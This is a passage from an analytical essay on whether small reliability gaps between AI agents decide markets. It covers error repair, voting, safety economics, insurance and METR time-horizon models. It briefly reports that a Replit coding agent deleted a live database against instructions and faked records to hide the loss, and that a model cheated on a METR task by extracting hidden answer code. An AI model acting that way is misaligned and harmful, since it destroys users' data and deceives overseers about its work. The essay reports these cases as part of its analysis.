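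Copies of one model can also share a limitation that voting cannot remove. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) study this using a mathematical model in which a designer gives each copy a different prompt and combines the outputs. To compile a list of references, for example, the designer might ask each copy about a different topic and merge the lists. They prove that combining outputs can help only if it produces something no single copy could, joins narrow outputs into a broader one, or moves the result away from a limit that constrains every copy. Their mathematical model leaves out random errors, the kind that voting corrects best.

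### Teams of agents in practice

Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT tested more varied work in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. In one kind, a supervising agent divided the work and checked the results. In another, the agents debated, and a third combined supervision with debate. In the simplest kind, the agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

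Teams helped most with financial analysis, where a supervised team raised the average success rate from 35% to 63%. The work was easy to divide because one agent could read company filings while another read the news. Teams did the most harm in a Minecraft planning task, where a single agent succeeded 57% of the time and the teams between 17% and 35%. To craft one item, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and finished in three moves. A supervised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting was necessary. On a benchmark of real software faults, teams did slightly worse than a single agent. Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

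Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents rarely helped once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The estimate behind this threshold weakened when they accounted for having only six benchmarks, but the threshold correctly predicted the result in 15 of 16 model-benchmark combinations from the last two benchmarks. If the threshold holds more widely, teamwork helps weak agents more than strong ones, which supports the repair argument, but it stops helping well below the success rates that most buyers would want.

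Checking by other agents also removed far fewer errors than the 90% in the worked example. In teams whose agents checked each other, factual errors fell by 23% on average and by 31% in financial analysis. If a checker removed only 23% of the errors at each step, the 99.5% and 99% agents would complete about 46% and 21% of their 200-step tasks, and the ratio between their completion rates would fall only from 2.7 to 2.2. A strong supervisor did not make up for weak workers either. On a web research benchmark, teams with strong workers and a weak supervisor did better than teams with weak workers and a strong supervisor in all three model families.

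The study does not directly test whether a buyer can make up for a weaker agent by spending more, because Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same computing budget. Each member of a team therefore had less to work with, whereas a buyer of cheap copies would presumably run more of them. The study also reports that unchecked teams multiplied errors by 17.2 and supervised teams by 4.4. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares these figures with its own formula for the probability that a team fails, but they measure the extra work that coordination problems caused. Measured by failed tasks, teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as single agents.

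### Short tasks, other qualities and human help

A lower price could also keep weaker agents in use, especially once repair has narrowed the gap. On a 10-step task, the 90% checker raises the two agents' success rates from 95% and 90% to 99.5% and 98.9%. If a finished task is worth $100 and a failure does no harm, the better agent is worth about $5 more per attempt without repair and about 60 cents more with it. The weaker agent's developer can easily cut its price by 60 cents. If most of the tasks buyers give agents are short, the most reliable agent will be worth little extra to many of them.

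Agents also differ in ways that a success rate doesn't measure. RAND, an American research organisation, published a working paper in April 2026 that models how several competing AI systems spread at once. According to Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *The AI market is unlikely to settle into a simple winner-take-all outcome*, a summary written by ChatGPT, the paper adds switching between systems to the Bass model, a standard description of how a new product spreads through a population. Users choose by comparing the net value of each system, which is the value they expect from it minus its cost. Value includes how well the system fits a company's software and legal obligations, and cost includes staff training and the trouble of switching. Leading, cheap and specialised systems can all grow at the same time because users weigh these factors differently.

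That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that users want different things. If every buyer cared mainly about finishing the same long tasks, the same agent would offer all of them the best relative net value. The summary also attributes to RAND the view that a low price is not a lasting advantage, which fits poorly with the idea that weaker agents can survive by being cheap. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) finds nearly the opposite pattern among American consumers, who are very sensitive to price and increasingly treat AI services as interchangeable. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) leaves open whether the market will have many specialised leaders or interchangeable models.

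A buyer can also have people do the steps that an agent does badly. Suppose the weaker agent matches its rival's 99.5% reliability on 190 of the 200 steps but gets each of the other ten right only 90% of the time. Its average step reliability is then about 99%, and it completes about 13% of its tasks. If a person does those ten steps without error for both agents, each completes about 39%. This closes the gap, but the buyer has to know which steps are weak and pay someone to do them.

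Gans and Goldfarb give another reason such a division of labour can work well. In their O-ring model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks of a job, so each task a machine takes over leaves more time for the rest. They call this mechanism "focus".

The essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* sets out the model in more detail, with the quality of a manual task proportional to the time the worker spends on it. Suppose a job has four tasks and a worker spends 10 hours a week on each. If an agent takes over two, the worker can spend 20 hours on each of the others and double their quality, which multiplies their combined contribution to output by four. If the agent does its two tasks half as well as the worker did, total output stays the same. Above that level, using the agent raises output even if it is still worse than the worker at those tasks.

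The example depends on tasks that people can do much better with more time. An employee who already gets a step right 99% of the time has almost no room to improve, so focusing on that step would help little in cases like the 200-step example. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may automate tasks in bundles, even when machines improve gradually. A firm that has people do the steps an agent does poorly might later automate the whole job at once, and the weaker agent would lose the human help that had kept it competitive. Their paper is about workers and their incomes, so applying it to rival sellers of agents is an inference.

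### Safety costs and longer tasks

If repair works, a safety measure puts its developer at much less of a disadvantage. With the 90% checker and one retry, a measure that lowers step reliability from 99.5% to 99.4% cuts success on 200-step tasks from 90% to 88%, while without repair it cuts success from 37% to 30%. To keep the cost per success unchanged, the developer has to lower the running price by about 5% instead of 46%. In the logit model with a market sensitivity of 10, a developer that starts with half of the market keeps 45% of it instead of 12%. These gains depend on whether a retry can fix the kind of failure that the measure causes. A monitoring system that blocks a harmless action will probably block it again on the second try.

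People who expect small gaps to decide the market reply that once agents can reliably finish 200-step tasks, companies will give them longer ones, because those save more of their employees' time. Over 2,000 steps, the same two agents with the same checker and one retry succeed about 35% and 11% of the time, a ratio of 3.1. Repair has shifted the gap to tasks about ten times as long without removing it. If the running and checking costs also rise tenfold, the weaker agent again cannot compete at any price above zero.

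To keep the repaired agents at about 90% and 80% over 2,000 steps, the checker would have to catch 99.9% of the weaker agent's errors with one retry, or about 99% with unlimited retries. The share of errors a checker misses has to fall about as fast as tasks grow. Tests written for short jobs may not improve that quickly, especially at catching mistakes that only show up many steps later.

Voting holds up much better as tasks get longer. With a required lead of two votes, the two agents complete 95% and 82% of their 2,000-step tasks, and with a lead of three both complete more than 99%. Meyerson and colleagues show that the necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so raising it by one vote is enough for a task many times as long. The gap therefore need not return on longer tasks if the work divides into small steps whose answers can be compared and whose errors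 are mostly independent. A buyer would have much more reason to pay for the better agent for a long legal review or a redesign of a company's software, where one misunderstanding can affect hundreds of later steps.

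## The view that safety measures help an agent get deployed

Some people doubt that buyers would see a safer agent as worse. The disputes about repair and price assume that a safety measure makes an agent worse at its job, and concern how many customers its developer then loses. But many safety measures prevent failures that companies fear, such as deleted data, wrong payments or leaked secrets. A company with these fears may pay extra for an agent that avoids such failures, or refuse to give any other agent access to its systems.

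### Where safety and reliability overlap

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a safe AI system as one that reliably works as intended. Under that definition, many accidents with agents are failures of both safety and reliability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted a live database despite instructions to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover the loss. In October 2026 an agent reportedly wiped a whole season of a Swedish television show before its premiere, destroying "hundreds of days" of production work (TechRadar, *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*). The distinction between a safety problem and a reliability problem makes little difference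 to the customer.

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" to mean only how bad an agent's failures are. They calculate the risk as the probability that the agent breaks a rule, multiplied by the average severity when it does. In their simulated customer service tests, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and each company's most capable models did best, so safety in this sense has improved along with capability. But Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an agent can behave consistently, and predict when it is likely to fail, while pursuing goals that its user does not share.

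Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition has pushed developers towards alignment, because the pressure to release new models also gave them strong reasons to build better alignment tools. His main evidence comes from Petri, an AI agent that audits other models through realistic conversations that try to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery or help with misuse. A second model scores the results. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025. Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with significant progress and describes xAI as an exception.

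The timing fits Rinehart's argument, but it doesn't show that competition caused the improvement. xAI faced the same competition, and the other developers may have worked on alignment because their staff cared about it or because they feared regulation. Rinehart also gives no evidence that customers chose models by their audit scores. His point about measurement is more convincing. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, says the audits gave researchers their first alignment score that they could try to improve. Published scores could also help buyers compare agents. Rinehart warns, though, that the trend may not continue after another large jump in capability.

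### When the safer agent is the better purchase

A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows why a buyer might choose an agent that succeeds less often. On the 200-step task with automatic checks and one retry, an agent with 99.5% step reliability completes about 90% of its attempts. Suppose its developer makes it save a copy before it deletes or overwrites anything, and stop if it can't. This lowers the success rate to 88%, but it also makes severe failures, such as the loss of a customer database, five times rarer. Severe failures add a term to the buyer's cost per success:

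cost per success = (running + checking + chance of a severe failure × its cost) / success rate

| | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 88% |
| Running and checking one attempt | $50 | $50 |
| Chance of a severe failure per attempt | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Expected severe loss per attempt, at $50,000 each | $50 | $10 |
| Cost per success, ignoring severe failures | $56 | $57 |
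| Cost per success, including severe failures | $111 | $68 |

A buyer who ignores severe failures would choose the agent without the safety measure and save about a dollar per finished task, but a buyer who counts them would choose the safer agent even if it cost $37 more per attempt to run. The measure is therefore a competitive advantage with the second kind of buyer.

The result depends on how much the buyer has to lose. If a severe failure cost less than about $1,400, the agent without the measure would be the better purchase. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. Under their rule, a company should automate a task when the expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. A bank and an advertising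 firm could both follow this rule and decide differently about the same safety measure.

Buyers also have to know the numbers in the table. Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, set out the conditions under which markets reward safe products. Companies and buyers both need accurate information about how safe the products are, which buyers can get before release or by seeing what goes wrong afterwards. Buyers also have to prefer safer products and act on that preference. A company whose product causes harm then loses sales and reputation, and may face lawsuits or tighter regulation. Askell and colleagues doubted these incentives would be strong enough for AI, because even experts find neural networks hard to interpret and much of the harm may fall on outsiders.

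How well an AI product meets these conditions depends on whom its safety measures help. Some measures make the agent better at the buyer's work, some protect the buyer from rare but large losses, and some mainly benefit people who neither bought nor sold the agent.

### Measures that improve the buyer's results

Buyers reward a safety measure most readily when they can see its benefit in everyday work. *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, an essay by AE Studio, an AI company that does alignment research, relies mainly on the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed RLHF as an alignment technique to make models less toxic and dangerous. According to AE Studio, the leading developers adopted it mainly because it made models much better at tasks and conversation, and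 they now need it to compete.

AE Studio adds ten research results in which techniques related to alignment also improved performance. In one, a small model that corrects another model's answers made those answers more helpful and less harmful. In another, feedback on each step of a model's reasoning improved its accuracy in mathematics.

These examples support only a limited claim. Several are methods for getting more correct answers, which a developer would want even if it cared nothing about safety. Another averages versions of a model from before and after RLHF to preserve some of the model's abilities, so it is also evidence that RLHF can weaken them. AE Studio accepts that not every alignment technique improves performance, and a list of favourable cases can't show how common they are. The argument is still strong for measures that improve the buyer's results, since leaving them out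 makes the product worse, but that also means developers need the least encouragement to adopt them.

### Measures that protect the buyer from large losses

Backups, approval for payments and limits on which files an agent may open can all prevent rare disasters. Buyers have good reason to want these measures but will often struggle to tell which agent is safer. Suppose a company tries both agents from the table on 500 tasks each. Most companies would come away with a better impression of the riskier agent, the one without the measure, because it will finish more tasks in about five out of six trials and has a 61% chance of getting through all 500 without a severe failure.

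A visible track record therefore has to combine the experience of many buyers. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database of incidents and near misses, and cite a programme in American medicine that used insurers' records of malpractice claims to make anaesthesia safer and reduce premiums. Buyers could also require test results before they deploy an agent. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it moves from a pilot to real work. If many buyers did this, an agent that fell below those levels could lose sales even if its success rate was very high.

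A developer that is liable for the loss also has a direct reason to prevent it, but contracts currently leave much of the loss with the buyer. Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, an archive of such terms, exclude damages for lost data and lost profits, with some exceptions, and limit other damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's business terms exclude indirect and consequential damages, and ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* counts clauses of this type on 292 of 352 platforms. A well-informed buyer who must bear the loss has a strong reason to choose the safer agent, but if the buyer is poorly informed, the developer has much less to gain from making the agent safer.

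Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a similar arrangement. One developer supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers, and only those businesses pay when it causes an accident. The developer still gains from making the model safer because the businesses will pay higher fees for it. But the developer has to bargain over those fees and receives only part of the value it creates, so it may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry. Tsoy assumes that safety investment never makes the model less useful, and the main analysis has only one developer. The paper therefore supports the claim that buyers' fear of accidents can give a developer a financial reason to invest in safety, but it doesn't show what happens when a rival offers a less safe model that finishes more tasks.

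Insurance can turn a difference in risk into a difference in price that buyers notice, but only if insurers charge less for safer agents. If an insurer charged $30 per attempt to cover severe failures by either agent in the table, the cost per success would be $89 without the safety measure and $91 with it, so the buyer would choose the riskier agent. With premiums of $50 and $10, which match the expected losses, the safer agent would cost much less per success. Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated group of customers. When every customer of the same product paid the same premium, those with little to lose overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per insured job, while some financial customers received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000.

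In practice, few insurers price the risk of agents. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to this risk was "silent", meaning it fell under older policies that were not written or priced with agents in mind. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup with a commercial interest in changing this. Fortune (2025) describes the company's plan to combine a safety standard, independent audits and insurance whose price reflects how safe an agent is.

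Many insurers are instead withdrawing cover. In January 2026 an American organisation that drafts standard insurance policies introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability cover, according to the law firm Fenwick. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that by August insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use such exclusions. Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies without adding exclusions, but Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) notes that they have few past claims to help them set prices. An exclusion leaves the buyer to bear the loss, which gives a cautious company more reason to choose a safer agent or to use none at all. Surveys suggest that fear of errors already slows adoption.

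### Measures that mainly protect other people

Suppose the severe failures in the table harmed strangers instead of the buyer, for example because the agent helped someone attack a hospital's computers. Including that harm, each finished task would still cost $111 without the safety measure and $68 with it. But the buyer would pay only $56 without it and $57 with it, and so would choose the riskier agent. Economists call such harm an externality, because it falls on people outside the sale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent, where the victims suffer harm that the developer does not.

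A filter that blocks help with biological weapons fits this description. Hardly any legitimate customer gains from it directly, and a research company may lose time when the filter wrongly blocks ordinary laboratory work. Buyers have more reason to pay for protection against loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. An agent that ignores an instruction to stop can damage the company using it, as Replit's agent did. But buyers will pay only to reduce the part of the risk that they bear. If a precaution costs $10 per task and prevents an expected loss of $1 to the buyer and $100 to everyone else, a buyer that considers only its own costs will not pay for it.

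People who expect the market to reward safety reply that law, reputation and procurement can make the seller bear the cost of these harms too. This view has some support from other industries. Askell and colleagues think drug companies avoid a race to the bottom on safety mainly because regulation, liability and market pressure make them pay for more of the harm they cause.

The law would have this effect on AI developers only if courts could trace a harm to a particular model and hold its developer responsible, even when a user misused it, and if the developer had enough money to pay. Askell and colleagues note that a company may give too little weight to a catastrophe that would cost more than the company owns, because it can't lose more than it has. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could cover catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. They suggest a shared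 insurance fund for developers, special liability rules and government support for larger ones. A government could also require a minimum level of safety before release, but it would need regulators who can measure safety. In Tsoy's model, such a minimum never reduces investment in safety, but a very strict one can drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so we can conclude little from the result about weapons or loss of control.

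Concern for reputation would encourage safety only if the public learned which developer's model was involved in an incident and enough customers changed supplier over harm done to strangers. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that large technology companies increasingly advertise their safety measures as a reason to choose them, but these claims mean little unless outsiders can check them. Reputation is also a poor defence against a catastrophe that has never happened, because no developer has a record of causing or preventing one.

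For procurement to encourage safety, large buyers would have to demand protections for other people, pay for tests of whether an agent has them, and account for enough sales that developers could not ignore their demands. Companies have some reason to do this when they are legally responsible for what their agents do to others. Air Canada, for instance, had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. Governments have a broader reason, since they often pay for disasters that affect the public. AE Studio suggests that governments give preference in contracts to developers that use the best alignment methods. A developer that met those terms could recover some of its safety costs from government sales, but it would still have to compete for private customers with rivals that did not meet them.

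## Do errors really multiply over long tasks?

If an agent's errors are independent and nobody repairs them, doubling the length of a task should square the success rate. An agent that completes half of its two-hour tasks should complete a quarter of its four-hour tasks and about 6% of its eight-hour tasks. In tests on varied tasks, success falls more slowly than this as tasks get longer, but in experiments that repeat one simple operation many times, it falls faster.

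### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., METR, 2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. The agent usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the version of the test that METR was still using in June 2026. The test has 228 tasks, mostly in software, and a program scores each result. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, typically collecting about four attempts per task, and averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate. Agents attempt each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

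METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for a task, T₅₀ is the agent's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, which corresponds to a b of about 1.

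Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest update on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) extrapolates METR's results using an index of many benchmarks and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading model on 1 September, though he presents the figure in order to criticise it. That would be two-thirds of a 40-hour week, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was only a quarter of its 50% horizon, so the extrapolation may well be too high.

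These estimates are too rough to separate close rivals. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early 2026, METR put its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the number literally, because the tests contained few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates too.

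Errors in the human times affect comparisons between agents less than the horizons themselves, because a systematic error would mostly move all agents' horizons together. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that such an error could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

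The definition of success can affect one agent's score much more than another's. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's horizon estimate depended heavily on how it treated such runs. A buyer would also want to know about the cheating, since an agent that fakes a result has not finished the work.

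### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's early results looked like radioactive decay. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of a task, measured in human time, is the same however far it has got. The success rate is then

success rate = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

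and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work but only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

This is pⁿ with time in place of steps. If a step takes a person three minutes, an agent with a 10-hour horizon has a step reliability of about 99.65%, and one with an 8-hour horizon has about 99.57%. A drop of less than a tenth of a percentage point in step reliability therefore shortens the horizon by a fifth.

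Ord's model also predicts that the horizon at 80% success should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, within the margin of error. Ord's curve fitted the data for several models roughly as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any of them fails the whole, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

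People did not fit the model so well. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then predict success on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but he also saw a statistical explanation. The human results combined people of different ability, and even if each person had a constant hazard, their average success rate would fall more slowly than a constant hazard predicts.

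### Hamilton's falling hazard

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which researchers use to study how long patients or machine parts survive. The curve lets the hazard change during a task:

success rate = 2^(−(t / T₅₀)ᵏ)

If the shape value k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If k is below 1, the hazard falls over time, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. It was about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Each time the elapsed time doubles, the hazard drops by about 24% if k is 0.6 and by about 35% if k is 0.37.

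Ord changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model, as he wrote in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He also noted that k had changed little as models improved. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout a task, but their hazard did not fall any faster.

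Others dispute that last point. One argument in the discussion of the forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* is that models' success curves have flattened over time and that Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the human slope. Ord had expected the same of that model and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate of its k was close to those of other models. The data may be too noisy to settle this. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's method, which gives each model its own slope, with a version that gives all models the same slope. The version with the shared slope predicted results on unseen tasks better on 11 of 12 measures.

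Suppose two agents have horizons of 10 and 8 hours and success curves of the same shape. The table compares their success rates under a constant hazard, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, and METR's curve with b = 1.

| Human time for the task | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% and 92% | 84% and 82% | 91% and 89% |
| 20 hours | 25% and 18% | 35% and 30% | 33% and 29% |
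| 100 hours | 0.1% and 0.02% | 6% and 4% | 9% and 7% |

On the 20-hour task, the better agent finishes 1.4 times as many attempts as its rival under a constant hazard, but only 1.2 times as many under either of the other curves. On the 100-hour task, the ratio is 5.7 under a constant hazard, 1.5 under the Weibull curve and 1.2 under METR's. As tasks get longer, the ratio keeps rising without limit under the Weibull curve, though much more slowly than pⁿ implies. Under METR's curve it can never exceed the ratio between the agents' horizons, which is 1.25 here. If METR's curve holds for very long tasks, an agent with a slightly longer horizon will finish only slightly more of them than its rival.

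The gap shrinks partly because the same difference in horizon now reflects a smaller difference in reliability. Under a constant hazard, the agent with the 8-hour horizon has a hazard 25% higher than its rival's. With a k of 0.6, its hazard is only 14% higher. The loss is larger for a given difference in hazard. With the same k, a 25% higher hazard throughout the task would cut the better agent's horizon from 10 hours to about 7 and its success rate on 20-hour tasks from 35% to 27%.

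Under pⁿ, the earlier agent with 99.5% step reliability would complete 2.7 times as many 200-step tasks as the one with 99%, and 154 times as many 1,000-step tasks. If both agents' hazards fell with a k of 0.6 and their 200-step completion rates stayed the same, the ratio on 1,000-step tasks would be about 14, and the better agent would finish 7% of them instead of 0.7%.

### The problem of 99% reliability

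A falling hazard improves the forecast for very long tasks but worsens it for short ones. Many buyers need an agent that almost never fails, so they care most about the short ones. An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would reach 99% success on tasks of up to nine minutes under a constant hazard, six minutes under METR's curve, and about half a minute under the Weibull curve.

METR's curve fits the existing results only slightly better than the Weibull curve, but in the fits Ord compared, the two curves' estimates of the 99% horizon differed about twentyfold. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in principle, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". He also notes that much useful work requires 99% reliability.

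More tests of the same kind would not easily resolve this. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Even a perfect agent scores 99% if one task in 100 is broken.

This makes the argument about small gaps hard to test where it would matter most. Suppose one agent fails 1% of its short jobs and another fails 2%. A company that runs 10,000 such jobs a month would have 100 failures with the first and 200 with the second. It would notice the difference within weeks, but no public time horizon would show it.

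### Why the hazard seems to fall

A falling hazard could have two explanations. Agents may get better at a task as they go, for example because they have understood the code or found the right files. Or the tasks may differ in difficulty, so that agents fail the hard ones early and only the easier ones are left. Ord raised this second possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, noting that when tasks have different constant hazards, the hazard averaged over them appears to fall.

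Suppose, for example, that an agent has 99.9% step reliability on half of its tasks and 98% on the other half, and that its chance of completing n steps is exactly pⁿ in each half. If every task has 100 steps, it completes 90% of the easier tasks and 13% of the harder ones, or 52% overall. Squaring 52% gives an estimate of 27% for 200-step tasks, but the agent would complete 42% of them because it still finishes 82% of the easier ones.

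METR's repeated runs suggest that differences between tasks explain much of the pattern. An agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each task, it would have passed all six attempts on fewer than 2% of them. The 20-run workflow tests by Li and colleagues showed the same pattern.

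The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. If the hazard were constant, an agent that completed 95% of two-minute tasks would complete only 46% of 30-minute tasks.

The two explanations have different implications for a buyer. A company that gives an agent varied jobs will see roughly the average curve, where small gaps widen slowly. A company with one kind of long job, such as moving old programs to a new system, needs to know the hazard for that job. If the agent doesn't recover from its mistakes there, errors may still multiply much as pⁿ predicts, even though the average over all jobs looks far better. Retries also help less than the average success rate suggests, because many failures come from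 tasks the agent would fail every time.

### Results from real work

Unlike most office work, METR's software tasks are self-contained and have clear goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for tasks that the company's own researchers hand to agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. If the hazard were constant, the rate for the longer tasks would have been about 21%. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, and a constant hazard would have meant 5% for the longer tasks.

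Both pairs of figures give a k a little under 0.5, which is closer to the human value than to most of Hamilton's values for models. But OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. They may hand over an eight-hour task only when it looks easy for an agent, which would flatten the curve. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the improvement.

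The kind of task mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

Naam used the same internal data, along with figures from Google, to estimate how long a task can be before agents fall below 80% success. He estimated about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. Under a constant hazard, a 46% success rate on tasks of around three hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes. Both of his estimates are shorter than that, so they also fit a falling hazard better.

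Naam discusses the objection that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible. If nobody could have completed 10% of them, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Impossible tasks would therefore shorten the 80% horizon and make the hazard seem to fall faster than it does. Even so, the estimates suggest that agents stop being reliable on much shorter tasks than METR's headline figures imply, and that differences in reliability matter even on tasks that take less than a week.

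The gap between tests and practice is wider for work that needs judgment. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Two agents with different error rates both fail such a task, so a buyer has no reason to pay more for either.

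### When one error leads to another

Sinha and colleagues studied how errors build up by using a task that varies in length but not in difficulty. They gave a model a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They supplied the plan and all the knowledge the task needed, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

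All but the smallest of the open models tested, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, got the first step right every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total less than half the time. If its reliability had been the same at every step, this result would imply about 95.5% per step, well below its first-step score. In this experiment the chance of failure at each step rose during the task, so success fell faster than one would expect from a short test.

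Sinha and colleagues then looked for the cause by editing the record of earlier turns that the model could see. When they filled it with correct answers, accuracy late in the task was still lower than at the start, so the length of the record explained part of the decline. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and the more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were less affected by the length of the record, but no less affected by errors in it.

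This effect is different from the multiplication in pⁿ. If a single error ruins the whole task, later errors make no difference. Self-conditioning matters when the first error is repairable, so it mostly makes retries less useful. With the earlier 90% checker and one retry, the 99% agent completes about 80% of its 200-step tasks. If seeing its mistake lowered its chance of success on the retry to 90%, it would complete about 68%. Removing the failed attempt from the record before the agent tries again should avoid some of this loss.

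Newer agents may also avoid self-conditioning. It disappeared when Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason before each answer, as most leading agents now do. Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in one turn, but models from different developers still varied widely. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps, while Claude Sonnet 4, the next best, completed 432. By the simple formula, GPT-5 made errors less than half as often per step, although the two models' step reliability differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This is the clearest experimental support for the claim that tiny differences become large ones over a long job. However, the job was artificial, and an ordinary program could do it perfectly.

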